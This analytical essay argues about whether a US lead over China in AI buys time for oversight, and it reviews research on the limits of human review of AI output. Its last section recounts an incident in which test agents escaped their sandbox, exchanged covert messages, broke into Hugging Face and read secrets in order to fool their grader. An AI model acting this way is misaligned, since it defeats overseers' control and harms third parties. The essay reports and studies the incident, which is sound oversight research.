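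Public scores may not reflect some differences here as well. But if they are roughly right, a company that stopped alone in November 2026 would have gained weeks at most, however far behind China was.

### A race without a finish line

Arbel and Tokson object to the idea of winning an AI race. They argue that the space race ended when someone reached the Moon, but military and economic competition in AI has no such endpoint. One country gets a capability, the other gets it a little later, and both continue. The only lasting victory would be to use a temporary advantage to conquer or permanently disable the rival, which they consider monstrous and likely to provoke nuclear escalation. They also think that when the leader accelerates, its followers often speed up too, because they have more to copy and can see what is possible.

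Arbel and Tokson recognise that some technological leads last. A few firms and countries have kept their advantage in advanced chipmaking machines and stealth aircraft for decades, because these technologies depend on factories, huge investments and practical knowledge that nobody can download. The best reply to their argument is that AI may be similar. A rival can copy an algorithm or distil a model, but it can't copy a data centre full of chips. If compute increasingly determines who has the best AI, the American lead will be harder to erode than its history suggests. Arbel and Tokson accept that chips and power are the most likely basis for a durable lead. They doubt that self-improving AI would create one by itself, since they expect diminishing returns and think followers would catch up once their own systems began to improve themselves.

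A temporary lead may be enough to buy time, even if the race has no finish line. The claim that leaders pull followers along is more important, and it favours slowing down. If Chinese laboratories advance mainly by copying, they will have less to copy when American laboratories slow down, and will take longer to reach dangerous capabilities than their present lag suggests. A six-month lead might then buy more than six months. This works only if American laboratories also stop releasing or publishing their advances and prevent theft, and it works less well the more Chinese laboratories can find the next advance themselves.

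## How much time can a lead buy?

If a rival works independently and as fast as the leader, a seven-month lead buys at most seven months. Seven months is a reasonable estimate of the American lead over China. China lagged by an average of seven months on Epoch AI's index from 2023 to 2025, and in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, Dan Wang put the American laboratories' lead at six to nine months in November 2026. But real rivals copy, steal and speed up, so the same lead can buy anything from no time to more than a year.

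### The basic sum

Suppose the leader needs D = 12 months of full-speed work to reach a dangerous level of capability, and the rival is L = 7 months of the same work behind. The rival has 19 months of work left, so at full speed it gets there in month 19. The leader can therefore take seven extra months, spreading its 12 months of work over 19 at an average of 63% of full speed. It could keep to that pace throughout, or work at full speed for 11 months, stop for seven and then do the last month's work.

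A leader that uses all of this time also reaches the dangerous level with no lead left. To be three months ahead at that point, it has to get there by month 16, so it gains only four months. The calculation also treats the leading American companies as a single developer, which is reasonable only if they all slow down together.

The time a lead can buy depends heavily on the rival's speed. If the rival works r times as fast as the leader does at full speed, it arrives in month (D + L)/r, and the leader can buy at most (D + L)/r − D months. A rival 1.5 times as fast arrives in month 12.7, which leaves the leader about three weeks. A rival 1.6 times as fast arrives first even if the leader never slows down. A rival only 10% faster cuts the seven months to 5.3, and if the danger were 36 months away instead of 12, the same 10% would cut them to 3.1.

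The table compares these cases with three others, which the following sections explain.

| The rival | Leader arrives at full speed | Latest date to which the leader can delay the danger | Time bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works independently at the same speed | Month 12 | Month 19 | 7 months |
| Works independently, 1.5 times as fast | Month 12 | Month 12.7 | 0.7 months |
| Steals the leader's model and methods today, then works at the same speed | Month 12 | Month 12 | None |
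| Gets half of its progress by copying the leader | Month 12 | Month 26 | 14 months |
| Works independently at the same speed, but both sides now work 3.5 times as fast | Month 3.4 | Month 5.4 | 2 months |

### A rival that steals

If a rival steals the leader's model and methods today, both have the same 12 months of work left. If the rival can also work as fast as the leader, the leader has no extra time to solve oversight problems.

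A later theft does less damage, because the leader keeps any time it has already gained. Suppose the leader has worked at 63% speed for ten months when the theft happens. It has done 6.3 months of work, and both sides have 5.7 months of work left, so the danger can arrive in month 15.7. The leader has gained 3.7 of the 7 months it would have gained without the theft.

American laboratories are poorly defended against this. Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, points out that the security start-up Hacktron broke into OpenAI in July by taking over two employees' accounts, and that a state's hackers would be far more capable. Like Aschenbrenner, Harjas worries most about the theft of an automated AI researcher.

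This gives a leader a reason to slow down even if it cares only about staying ahead. In the calculation above, a leader that finishes in month 12 at full speed but has its model stolen the same day has no lead. One that takes until month 17, and uses the extra five months to make theft impossible, still has a two-month lead. *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, similarly suggests that holding back capabilities while rushing to improve security could leave the United States further ahead of China when superhuman AI arrives. The argument is weakest on security, since five months may not be enough to keep out a determined state.

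### A rival that copies

The time a lead buys depends on how much of the rival's progress comes from copying the leader. Suppose a share h of the rival's progress comes from its own work, and the rest rises and falls with the leader's pace. If the leader stops completely, the rival continues at a fraction h of its old speed and needs L/h months to close a lead of L months. If h is one half, a seven-month lead buys 14 months. The limit on bought time is the same if the leader slows down instead of stopping. A rival that could only copy would never overtake the leader, however slowly the leader went.

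The AI Futures Project put the American lead at about four to eight months in August, but estimated that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. These figures imply that Chinese laboratories would advance at a third to two thirds of their current pace without new American work to draw on.

In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that anyone considering a slowdown should ask what the gap would become if the United States slowed down. They separate the capabilities China develops with its own chips, talent and data from those it gets from the United States. The American contribution includes distillation, smuggled chips, espionage, researchers who return to China, training environments that Chinese companies buy, and the use of American models in Chinese research.

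These sources wouldn't all end at the same time. If American companies stopped improving their models, Chinese developers would soon have nothing better to distil, but smugglers could go on delivering chips and returning researchers would still know what they had learned. Chinese laboratories could also spend months absorbing already public American work, so they might not slow down at first. The formula L/h ignores that delay and therefore somewhat overestimates the time a lead buys. tilmanr and Schaeffer focus mostly on distillation because it may contribute a lot to Chinese models and is comparatively easy to stop.

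### When everyone speeds up

If AI begins to do much of the work of AI research, the same lead in capability can last for less time. Suppose both sides start to work 3.5 times as fast as today. The rival then covers seven months of today's progress in two, so a lead of that size gives the leader only two months. Safety researchers could still do seven months of work in that time if AI sped them up by the same factor. A legislature, a court or a human reviewer would probably have only two months for work that takes seven.

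The lead shrinks like this only if both sides speed up at the same time. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, models the feedback loop between better AI and faster AI research, with computing power for experiments held constant. A developer in that loop speeds up because its own AI has become good enough to help with the research.

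A rival that is behind also speeds up later. Suppose the 3.5-fold speed-up begins when a developer has seven months of work left at today's pace. The leader reaches that point in month 5 and finishes in month 7. The rival reaches it in month 12 and finishes in month 14. The lead is still seven months, but the leader now works 3.5 times as fast, so it can make more than two years of progress at today's pace before the rival finishes.

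The rival would speed up earlier if it could use the leader's models for its own research. An American company that sells access to its best research model may therefore shorten the American lead in calendar time, even if Chinese developers never distil or steal the model. Keeping such models private would protect the lead, but the company would lose revenue and outsiders would find it harder to check what the models can do.

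### What an advantage in chips adds

The lead discussed so far is in models. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for Forethought in October, Avi Parrack (2026) argues that the more important American advantage is in computing power. By "pacing" he means running frontier research below its maximum speed, for instance by capping the computing power that laboratories use for it, while continuing to deploy AI. He accepts that this would be good for safety, and concludes that it would not be too dangerous for national security because the United States is years ahead in computing power, though only months ahead in research.

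He estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, while Wang estimates about seven times. The gap between individual laboratories is smaller, with one leading American laboratory having about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that this advantage could make the American laboratory's research about 1.9 times as fast when the two have equally good AI. Research speed rises more slowly than compute because some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

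The two numbers are consistent with a simple rule in which research speed grows with the square root of compute, since √3.5 is about 1.9. If that rule holds, the American laboratory has several choices:

| Compute the American laboratory spends on research | Share of what it could spend | Its research speed (Chinese laboratory = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 100% | 1.9 |
| Twice the Chinese amount | 57% | 1.4 |
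| The same as the Chinese laboratory | 29% | 1 |

The leader could match the Chinese pace with less than a third of its compute and put the rest into safety, security and serving customers. Or, to take Parrack's example, it could use twice as much compute as its rival and still pull further ahead.

If American laboratories really worked 1.9 times as fast as Chinese ones, however, the gap should have grown steadily between 2023 and early 2026, and it didn't. One explanation is that AI was not yet doing enough of the research for extra chips to matter that much, and Parrack does expect compute to increase speed more readily as AI improves. Another is that Chinese laboratories made up the difference by copying.

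The second explanation allows a rough check on the AI Futures Project's estimate. If Chinese laboratories would advance at 1/1.9, or 53%, of the American pace on their own, and copying supplies the rest, a seven-month lead buys 7 × 1.9, or about 13 months. The AI Futures Project arrived at about a year by estimating how long China would need to catch up if the United States halted. Neither figure is precise, and the agreement may be luck. But a year seems a better central estimate than seven months of the time the American lead could buy, provided that the United States prevents theft and all its leading companies slow down.

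Parrack adds that pacing might slow the United States little or not at all. In 2026 failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release set OpenAI back by weeks to months. Its agents had escaped from test environments, and the company notified more than 100 organisations that its agents had misbehaved. If a steadier pace would have avoided these setbacks, sprinting may not have been faster. One company's setbacks in one year are weak evidence for that. And if pacing didn't slow the United States at all, dangerous AI would arrive on the same date, so the country would get more careful work but no extra time.

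He also thinks the United States could tolerate a smaller lead in model quality because it could run far more AI. If the models were roughly equal, nine times the compute would mean about nine times as many AI workers, enough to set several defenders against every Chinese attacker. If China used half of its one unit of compute for research and the United States used the same amount of its nine, the United States would have 8.5 units left for deployment and China would have 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1. If three American companies each used as much compute for research as China did, the ratio would be 15 to 1.

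This means the leader can keep less of its lead in reserve. A government that had planned to stay three months ahead might instead use all seven months of its lead and let China draw level. Having more AI workers gives the United States more resources to deal with a Chinese system that nobody can control, but it doesn't delay the day China builds one.

### Three ways the compute argument could fail

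One of three objections Parrack considers is that China might pool its compute while the United States could not. The Chinese government could order its companies to combine their chips, whereas American companies are competitors and would face legal obstacles. Parrack's own figures partly answer this objection. He calculates that each leading American laboratory could match half of China's total compute with a small fraction of its own. The size of that fraction depends on how American chips are distributed. If the United States has nine units of compute and China has one, an American laboratory with a fifth of the national total has 1.8 units, which is more than a fully pooled China. A laboratory with a tenth has 0.9, which is slightly less. Pooling is therefore a serious threat if America's chips are spread thinly, and a weaker one if a few companies hold most of them.

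Another objection is that export controls might fail after the United States has slowed down. In the Institute for Progress projections that Astral Codex Ten discussed in 2025, the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if there were no smuggling. Smuggling at the usual rate would reduce that to ten times, and direct sales of advanced American chips to China could reduce it to 1.7 times. These ratios describe new chips, so the total stock would change more slowly. But if the national advantage eventually fell from nine times to 1.7 times, and the advantage between leading laboratories shrank in proportion, the American laboratory would go from 3.5 times its rival's compute to about two thirds of it, and could no longer slow down safely. A government that relies on its chips to make a slowdown safe therefore has to enforce the controls for as long as the slowdown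 lasts, and be ready to speed up if they fail.

If the United States misjudged the gap and let China pull ahead by accident, it could use its spare compute to catch up. If China got two months ahead and the American laboratory then returned to full speed, at 1.9 times the Chinese pace, the laboratory would gain 0.9 months on China every month and catch up in a little over two months. It could return to full speed quickly because pacing leaves the chips in place, and a company can move them from customers back to research. The AI Futures Project also says that the United States could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent.

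This works only if the United States notices in time. If it discovered a secret Chinese project a year late, it would need 13 months at full speed to catch up, assuming it had matched the Chinese pace until it fell behind. If China's AI had meanwhile begun to speed up its own research, the American advantage in chips might not be enough to close the gap.

### How much delay particular rules would produce

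The figures above are upper limits on how much time a leader can gain. The actual amount depends on how the leader slows down, and some measures that sound large have little effect.

Under a waiting period, a company must wait a set time before using a new model to help build more capable ones. In November 2026 Amodei proposed starting with 60 to 90 days, and said that Anthropic would try 14. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of how much such measures would delay two milestones. The first is AI as good as the best human researchers at AI research, which would fully automate that work. The second is AI that could automate nearly all white-collar work.

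| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

In the model, delaying one pretraining run by six weeks while other research continues postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

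During a waiting period, research continues with the help of an older model. How much this slows research depends on how much better the new model would have been. If AI's usefulness for research doubled every year, a model three months behind would be 84% as useful as the newest. If it doubled every three months, the older model would be only half as useful. The same rule causes more delay as progress speeds up, which helps explain why the later milestone is pushed back further than the earlier one. The AI Futures Project counts this as an advantage because it sees the most risk when progress is fast. People who doubt that AI will greatly accelerate its own development also have less reason to object, since they would expect the rule to change little.

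The six-week delay sets the company back only two or three days because pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, is only one part of the work. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, list the others: experiments to improve algorithms and data, producing and filtering data, and running existing models inside the company to help with all of this. During the six weeks, researchers can keep finding better methods and use the idle chips for experiments. When the run starts, it uses those better methods and can produce a better model than the original run would have. The company mainly loses six weeks of help from the new model. Two or three days is about 5% to 7% of six weeks, which implies that this help, together with anything else the company lost, would have contributed about that share of its progress over the period.

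A cap on research compute would do much more. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that letting companies use no more than 15% of their compute to improve capabilities from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. In their example of how a company might divide its compute, this work takes 64%, so the cap would leave it with about 23% of the compute it had before. Under the square-root rule, research would then run at about 48% of its old speed, and 12 months of work would take 25 months, a similar delay.

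A cap and a waiting period also add time at different stages. The AI Futures Project expects a cap at a constant percentage to add most of its time while AI is still relatively weak. A waiting period allows faster progress at that stage and slows it more later, when the systems are more dangerous and can help more with safety research. Two policies that delay the same milestone equally can therefore differ in how much they help oversight work.

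All these estimates are very uncertain. Lifland describes the waiting-period figures as medians of wide distributions. They also assume, generously, that the 60-to-90-day rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. A company that could exempt minor updates would lose less time. In August the forecasters' median dates for AI that fully automates coding ranged from 2027 to 2030, and in their models a rule's effect depends on when it begins. The differences between the measures, such as the months gained by slowing all research compared with the days gained by postponing one training run, are more trustworthy than the exact numbers.

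These delays also apply only to American AI, so they have to be shorter than the lead. On the basic calculation, the waiting period's delay of 3.5 to 5 months would be shorter than the seven-month lead. The compute cap's one-year delay would be too long unless China also slowed down, either by choice or because it had less to copy.

### What cheap safety rules cost

Most safety legislation requires much less than a slowdown. In the same 2025 essay, Scott Alexander estimated that the rules then under discussion (California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal law) would add only 1% to 2% to the cost of training a model. They mainly required the largest companies to publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and report the results.

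He started with the yearly budgets of two nonprofits that already ran such tests, which he put at $5 million for METR and $15 million for Apollo Research. He assumed that a large company would pay $25 million for the same work. He expected training GPT-6 to cost at least $25 billion, so testing would add about 0.1%. People at AI laboratories told him that staff, complexity and delay would cost more than the tests, and suggested 1% overall. He allowed another 1% for outside audits and technology to verify where chips are, which he expected to be demanded next. With 2% added to its costs, an American company that could have trained a model ten times as large as China's best could train one about 9.8 times as large.

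Alexander equates a tenfold advantage in compute with one to two years. If each doubling of compute is worth the same number of months, a 2% cost shortens the American lead by three to six days. He accepts that he could be wrong by a factor of ten. A 10% cost would shorten the lead by two to four weeks. He also imagines ten rules that each cost 10%, which he says could tip a close race. Compounded, those costs would shorten the lead by five to ten months, which is roughly all of it.

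The estimate is convincing for the rules it covers, but it converts most burdens into money, and a company can't always make up lost time by spending more. A waiting period would leave a company with almost as many chips, yet Lifland's figures suggest it could delay AI by months. The estimate also excludes rules meant to slow companies down. Alexander writes that regulations strong enough to do that might come later, and that the threat from China would then be a relevant objection. By late 2026 Amodei and the AI Futures Project were proposing such rules.

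Alexander also leaves aside the effect of regulating AI's users. He thinks this could be more serious, because China's best chance is to put AI to work faster across its economy. He gives the example of a Colorado law that requires schools, hospitals and businesses to assess the AI systems they use for discrimination. But he also argues that safety rules might increase the American lead. SB 53 makes companies report how they protect their models from theft, and tracking AI chips would make them harder to smuggle.

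His figures are evidence against opponents' claim that any safety rule would let China win the race. They give much less support to the idea that a lead buys time. A rule that slows the leader by three to six days also delays dangerous AI by only about that long, so its value has to come from what companies and regulators learn through it, or from the thefts and accidents it prevents.

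## Do the limits of human judgement persist as AI improves?

A slowdown helps oversight only if people use the extra months to get better at checking AI. Part of the difficulty comes from how human attention, trust and skill work, and researchers described this problem long before modern AI. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) studied people who supervised automated factories and flight decks. She argued that designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, which usually means watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

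Bainbridge wrote that an operator has "an impossible task" when asked to check a computer that was installed because human judgement wasn't good enough. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the operator can't follow its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether they look acceptable, which relies on the same judgement the computer was installed to replace.

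### Deferring to the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer and discount evidence against it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI in pathology, describes a strict way to measure it. Researchers count the cases in which someone gives the right answer and then drops it because the machine gave a wrong one.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the evidence from medicine. In one experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced readers' share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20%, and that of the most experienced fell from 82% to 46%. The researchers had invented the suggestions and made them wrong far more often than a real product would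 be, so the results show that wrong suggestions can mislead experts, but not how often this would happen in a clinic.

An AI system can also mislead people by missing something. Ten British breast-screening readers typically found 71% of a set of cancers by themselves, but only 39% of the same cancers when they worked with an AI system that had not flagged them.

People defer to AI partly because checking takes effort, which seems unnecessary when the machine is usually right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's labels. They were less likely to correct a wrong label if doing so took extra work or if they thought well of AI. Training may not prevent this deference. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 doctors who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received faulty advice from a language model still reasoned less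 accurately than those who received sound advice. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the course may have helped somewhat.

### Missing rare errors

Bainbridge cites experiments from around 1950 which found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

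People are also more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a classic experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in half of the images, but 30% when they appeared in 1%. Mitroff and Biggs (2014), in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, found the same pattern in millions of rounds of a phone game in which players search luggage X-rays for banned items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

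Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 pieces of AI output, 10 of which contain an error, and the developer then releases a model that makes only one error per 1,000. The table applies the detection rates from the game.

| Model | Errors per 1,000 outputs | Share the reviewer catches | Errors that get through | Outputs reviewed per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 10 | 92% | 0.8 | 109 |
| New, if detection stays the same | 1 | 92% | 0.08 | 1,087 |
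| New, if detection falls | 1 | 27% | 0.73 | 3,704 |

The new model is ten times as reliable, yet almost as many errors get through review as before. If the reviewer caught fewer than 20% of the new model's errors, more would get through than with the old model. Better models also produce more work to review. If output grew eightfold, as code output per engineer had at Anthropic, about 5.8 errors would get through in the same amount of time as 0.8 did before.

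These detection rates are for particular kinds of object in a game, and someone reading code carefully may do better. The result also depends on the reviewer catching nearly all of the old model's errors. A reviewer who caught only half of them would have let five through, but could let through at most one of the new model's.

In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out why people miss more targets when targets are rare. People remain about as good at telling a target from a harmless object, but they demand more evidence before they report one. This is partly sensible. Suppose a suspicious pattern is ten times as common in faulty outputs as in sound ones. With 10 errors per 1,000 outputs, an output that shows the pattern has about a 9% chance of being faulty. With one error per 1,000, the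 chance is only 1%, so a reviewer who ignores the pattern will nearly always be right. The effect was not significantly smaller in professionals than in novices. Small studies reported larger effects than big ones, which suggests that the published average is too high.

Employers can make targets seem less rare by planting some. Airports already do this by adding images of guns and explosives to X-rays of real bags. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) found that planted targets helped people spot real ones in a laboratory search for letters, but mainly when the real targets resembled the planted ones. Planting known bugs in AI-written code would therefore mainly help a company's reviewers find similar bugs, and its next model might make different mistakes.

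Adding reviewers can lead to more missed errors. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, individual students missed 51% of them, and majority votes missed even more. This happens because a majority vote catches fewer errors than a single reviewer when each reviewer misses more than half of them. If three reviewers each spot 27% of errors, a majority vote catches only 18%. If one objection is enough to stop an output, they catch 61%, though with more false alarms. Even the 61% figure assumes that the reviewers miss errors independently, and Epping and colleagues found that people who work under the same conditions tend to make the same mistakes.

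The same researchers had more success with a different procedure in a field experiment, in which 290 people judged cells and 20% of the cells were cancerous. People's combined yes-or-no votes missed 28% of the cancerous cells. When people instead estimated probabilities, and the researchers corrected for their tendency to guess too low, the combined answers missed only about 9%. The correction requires similar cases with known answers, which a company may not have for the newest work of its newest model.

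### Losing the skill to check

Skills fade when people stop using them. Bainbridge pointed out that an operator who has only watched a machine for years may no longer be experienced at running it, yet has to take over when something has gone wrong and the job is harder than usual. The first people to supervise an automated process can rely on skills they learned by doing the work themselves, which later generations won't have.

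The best-known recent evidence comes from a 2025 study of colonoscopies in Poland by Budzyń and colleagues, which Sánchez examines in detail. Four centres had introduced AI that highlights possible growths on the screen. The researchers compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after, 1,443 in total, by 19 experienced doctors. The share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. However, this was an observational study of existing records, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some or all of the drop.

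*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026) found no such loss in a Norwegian trial. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and counted the procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
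|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped inexperienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in either group between the first phase and the last. They couldn't rule out a small loss, but their results are hard to reconcile with a loss as large as the one the Polish study reported. Some of the inexperienced doctors did very few procedures in the last phase. The evidence so far doesn't settle whether a few months of AI assistance weakens a trained doctor's skill, and neither study can show what happens to people who have AI from their first day of training.

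### Work that the reviewer can't check

An evaluation gap appears when the work goes beyond what the reviewer could produce or check. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people a coding agent and six short programming tasks each. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained an error that the supplied tests didn't detect. The participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions, but they left 43 of the 71 hidden errors in the code. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

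In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking beyond running the tests. But in 23 cases the extra check was generic, such as rerunning the example provided or asking the agent to review its own work. In one task the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds. Participants could have exposed the error by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should have left a balance of zero, but they had to think of trying it. In five cases participants produced evidence of the error and misread it.

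Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden errors and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although these groups had only six and seven members. Experience with AI agents made no difference. The tasks were short and the stakes low, so professionals working on their own software might check more carefully, but they would also have far more code to read.

The gap can persist when the AI is right. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases. Those who could consult GPT-4 scored 76% and those who couldn't scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Sánchez suggests, though the trial didn't test this, that the doctors couldn't easily tell when to accept its advice, because checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one.

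Experts already use AI to check AI. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI-written reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Several were impressed that the AI had read the papers' code, which they thought a human reviewer wouldn't do. One scientist used an AI coding tool to verify criticisms based on the code. Another thought a criticism was correct but couldn't be certain without reading all the code.

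### The oversight paradox

*The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, argues that people need practice to stay competent enough to oversee an AI system, but better systems take over more of that practice. Better AI can therefore make people worse at catching its mistakes. For example, a lawyer who reviews AI-drafted contracts for two years gradually gets worse at noticing what a draft has left out. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but a law that guarantees somebody is able to intervene can't ensure that they will know when to do so.

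The studies of trust and rare errors support the paradox better than the evidence on lost skill does. Also, a weaker human checker doesn't always make the result worse. In a Swedish trial with about 106,000 participants, also in Sánchez's review, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women screened, compared with 5.0 for standard screening by two readers. AI support also reduced reading work by 44%. The AI marked spots on images for a radiologist to examine and judge. If the radiologists became somewhat less alert, the AI more than made up for it.

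Screening software, however, has no aims of its own, so radiologists don't have to check whether it is deliberately hiding a tumour. Oversight of advanced AI has to work against systems that might conceal what they are doing, as the agents that tried to hack into their own grader might have done. The experiments above all involve unintentional errors. A system trying to deceive a reviewer could choose the errors that people are worst at noticing, so the measured detection rates probably overstate how often reviewers would catch deliberate deception.

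### Does the problem depend on how capable the AI is?

As AI improves, the reviewer's task changes, mostly for the worse. Critics of the idea that a lead buys time often describe the limits of human judgement as independent of AI capability, which is true of the human mind but not of the task.

| Limit | As AI improves | What can reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Probably grows, because a better record earns more trust | Making corrections easy, and having reviewers form their own view first |
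| Short attention span | Stays the same | Shorter shifts and automatic alarms |
| Missing rare errors | Grows as errors become rarer | Planted errors, and better ways to combine several people's judgements |
| Loss of skill | Probably grows as people hand over more work | Regular practice without AI |
| Evaluation gap | Grows, unless the AI makes its work easier to check | More expert reviewers, and work in smaller steps |

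Dissanayake and colleagues have some evidence on how quickly trust returns. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors that came straight after a task on which the agent had visibly failed, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had six people, so the evidence is only suggestive. But if a single success is enough to make people relax, reviewers will almost never be alert when a model fails visibly once in a thousand tasks.

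The evaluation gap is the hardest of these limits to reduce, because training reviewers can't make them better than every future model. But the size of the gap depends on the form of the work as well as its difficulty. A radiologist can check a marked spot on a scan in seconds, while a diagnosis in fluent prose takes nearly as long to check as to make. A more capable system could narrow the gap if developers made it break its work into pieces that people can verify, or used other AI systems to help check it.

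The critics are right that these difficulties don't shrink by themselves as AI improves, but extra time may still be useful. In the coding study, participants fixed 28% of hidden errors in the first round and 51% in the second, after they had seen how their earlier solutions did. Some of that improvement may be ordinary practice at the tasks, but people got better at choosing what to check within a single session.

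### What a lead can change

A lead over China doesn't lengthen American reviewers' attention spans. The leader also encounters each new kind of failure first, before anyone has examples to train reviewers on. Its advantage is that it has time to use slower methods. Bainbridge noted that if people must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to make them in a way and at a pace that people can follow, even when that is less efficient. A leader that slowed to 63% of full speed, as in the earlier calculation, could use the extra time to have its AI work in small steps, keep some engineers writing code by hand, and let reviewers look for errors. Whether a company would do so depends on its incentives as well as its lead.

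Once the lead is gone, the company will again face pressure to drop whatever slows it down. The extra time therefore does lasting good only if the company uses it to develop ways of working that it can keep without slowing down much.

Some of the necessary research fits into a lead of several months. A company could test a new review screen, a voting rule or a set of planted errors in weeks. Finding out whether people keep their skills takes longer. The Polish study used six months of records and didn't settle the question, and the Norwegian trial ran from November 2021 to June 2025. AI might speed up the analysis, but researchers can't observe three years of a doctor's or an engineer's practice in seven months.

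## Which oversight difficulties come from institutions and training methods?

Even an expert reviewer with perfect attention can check only what the employer makes available, and needs the employer's permission to stop anything. In the summer of 2026, people at OpenAI saw several signs that the company's AI agents were escaping their test environment. The tests continued, and the agents broke into Hugging Face's servers.

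### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

OpenAI tested how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it didn't intend to release could exploit flaws in software. It ran the test without some of the usual safeguards so that the results would show the models' full abilities. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and offline, but the agents found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the agents' behaviour for the evaluation nonprofit METR. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

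The dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date | What OpenAI staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | The significance of this did not reach the leaders who handled the July outage |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents in the test | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
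| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service | They rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Nothing, while the agents broke into Hugging Face | Nothing |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had attacked it | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its own data |
| 19–20 July | Another alert led staff to the agents, and then to the link with Hugging Face | They stopped the tests and told Hugging Face, and OpenAI went public on 21 July |

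Almost eight weeks passed between the first sighting and the decision to stop the tests. By then the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

The warnings reached people with different jobs. One team saw agents behaving strangely, the on-call staff saw suspicious network traffic, and the July responders saw a security hole and closed it. As far as OpenAI's account shows, nobody connected these warnings. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists weaknesses in how staff escalated early warnings as one of the causes.

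OpenAI already had monitors that check its models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it didn't run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitors knowing what the agents had done. An alert also isn't enough if staff don't act on it, and they let the test continue after receiving one on 27 June, two weeks before the breach.

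The new rule for the most severe alerts may therefore matter more than the extra monitoring. Staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, whereas in June somebody had to see a reason to stop. OpenAI also clarified who can stop a run and who can approve a restart, and it paused some of its training while it made these changes.

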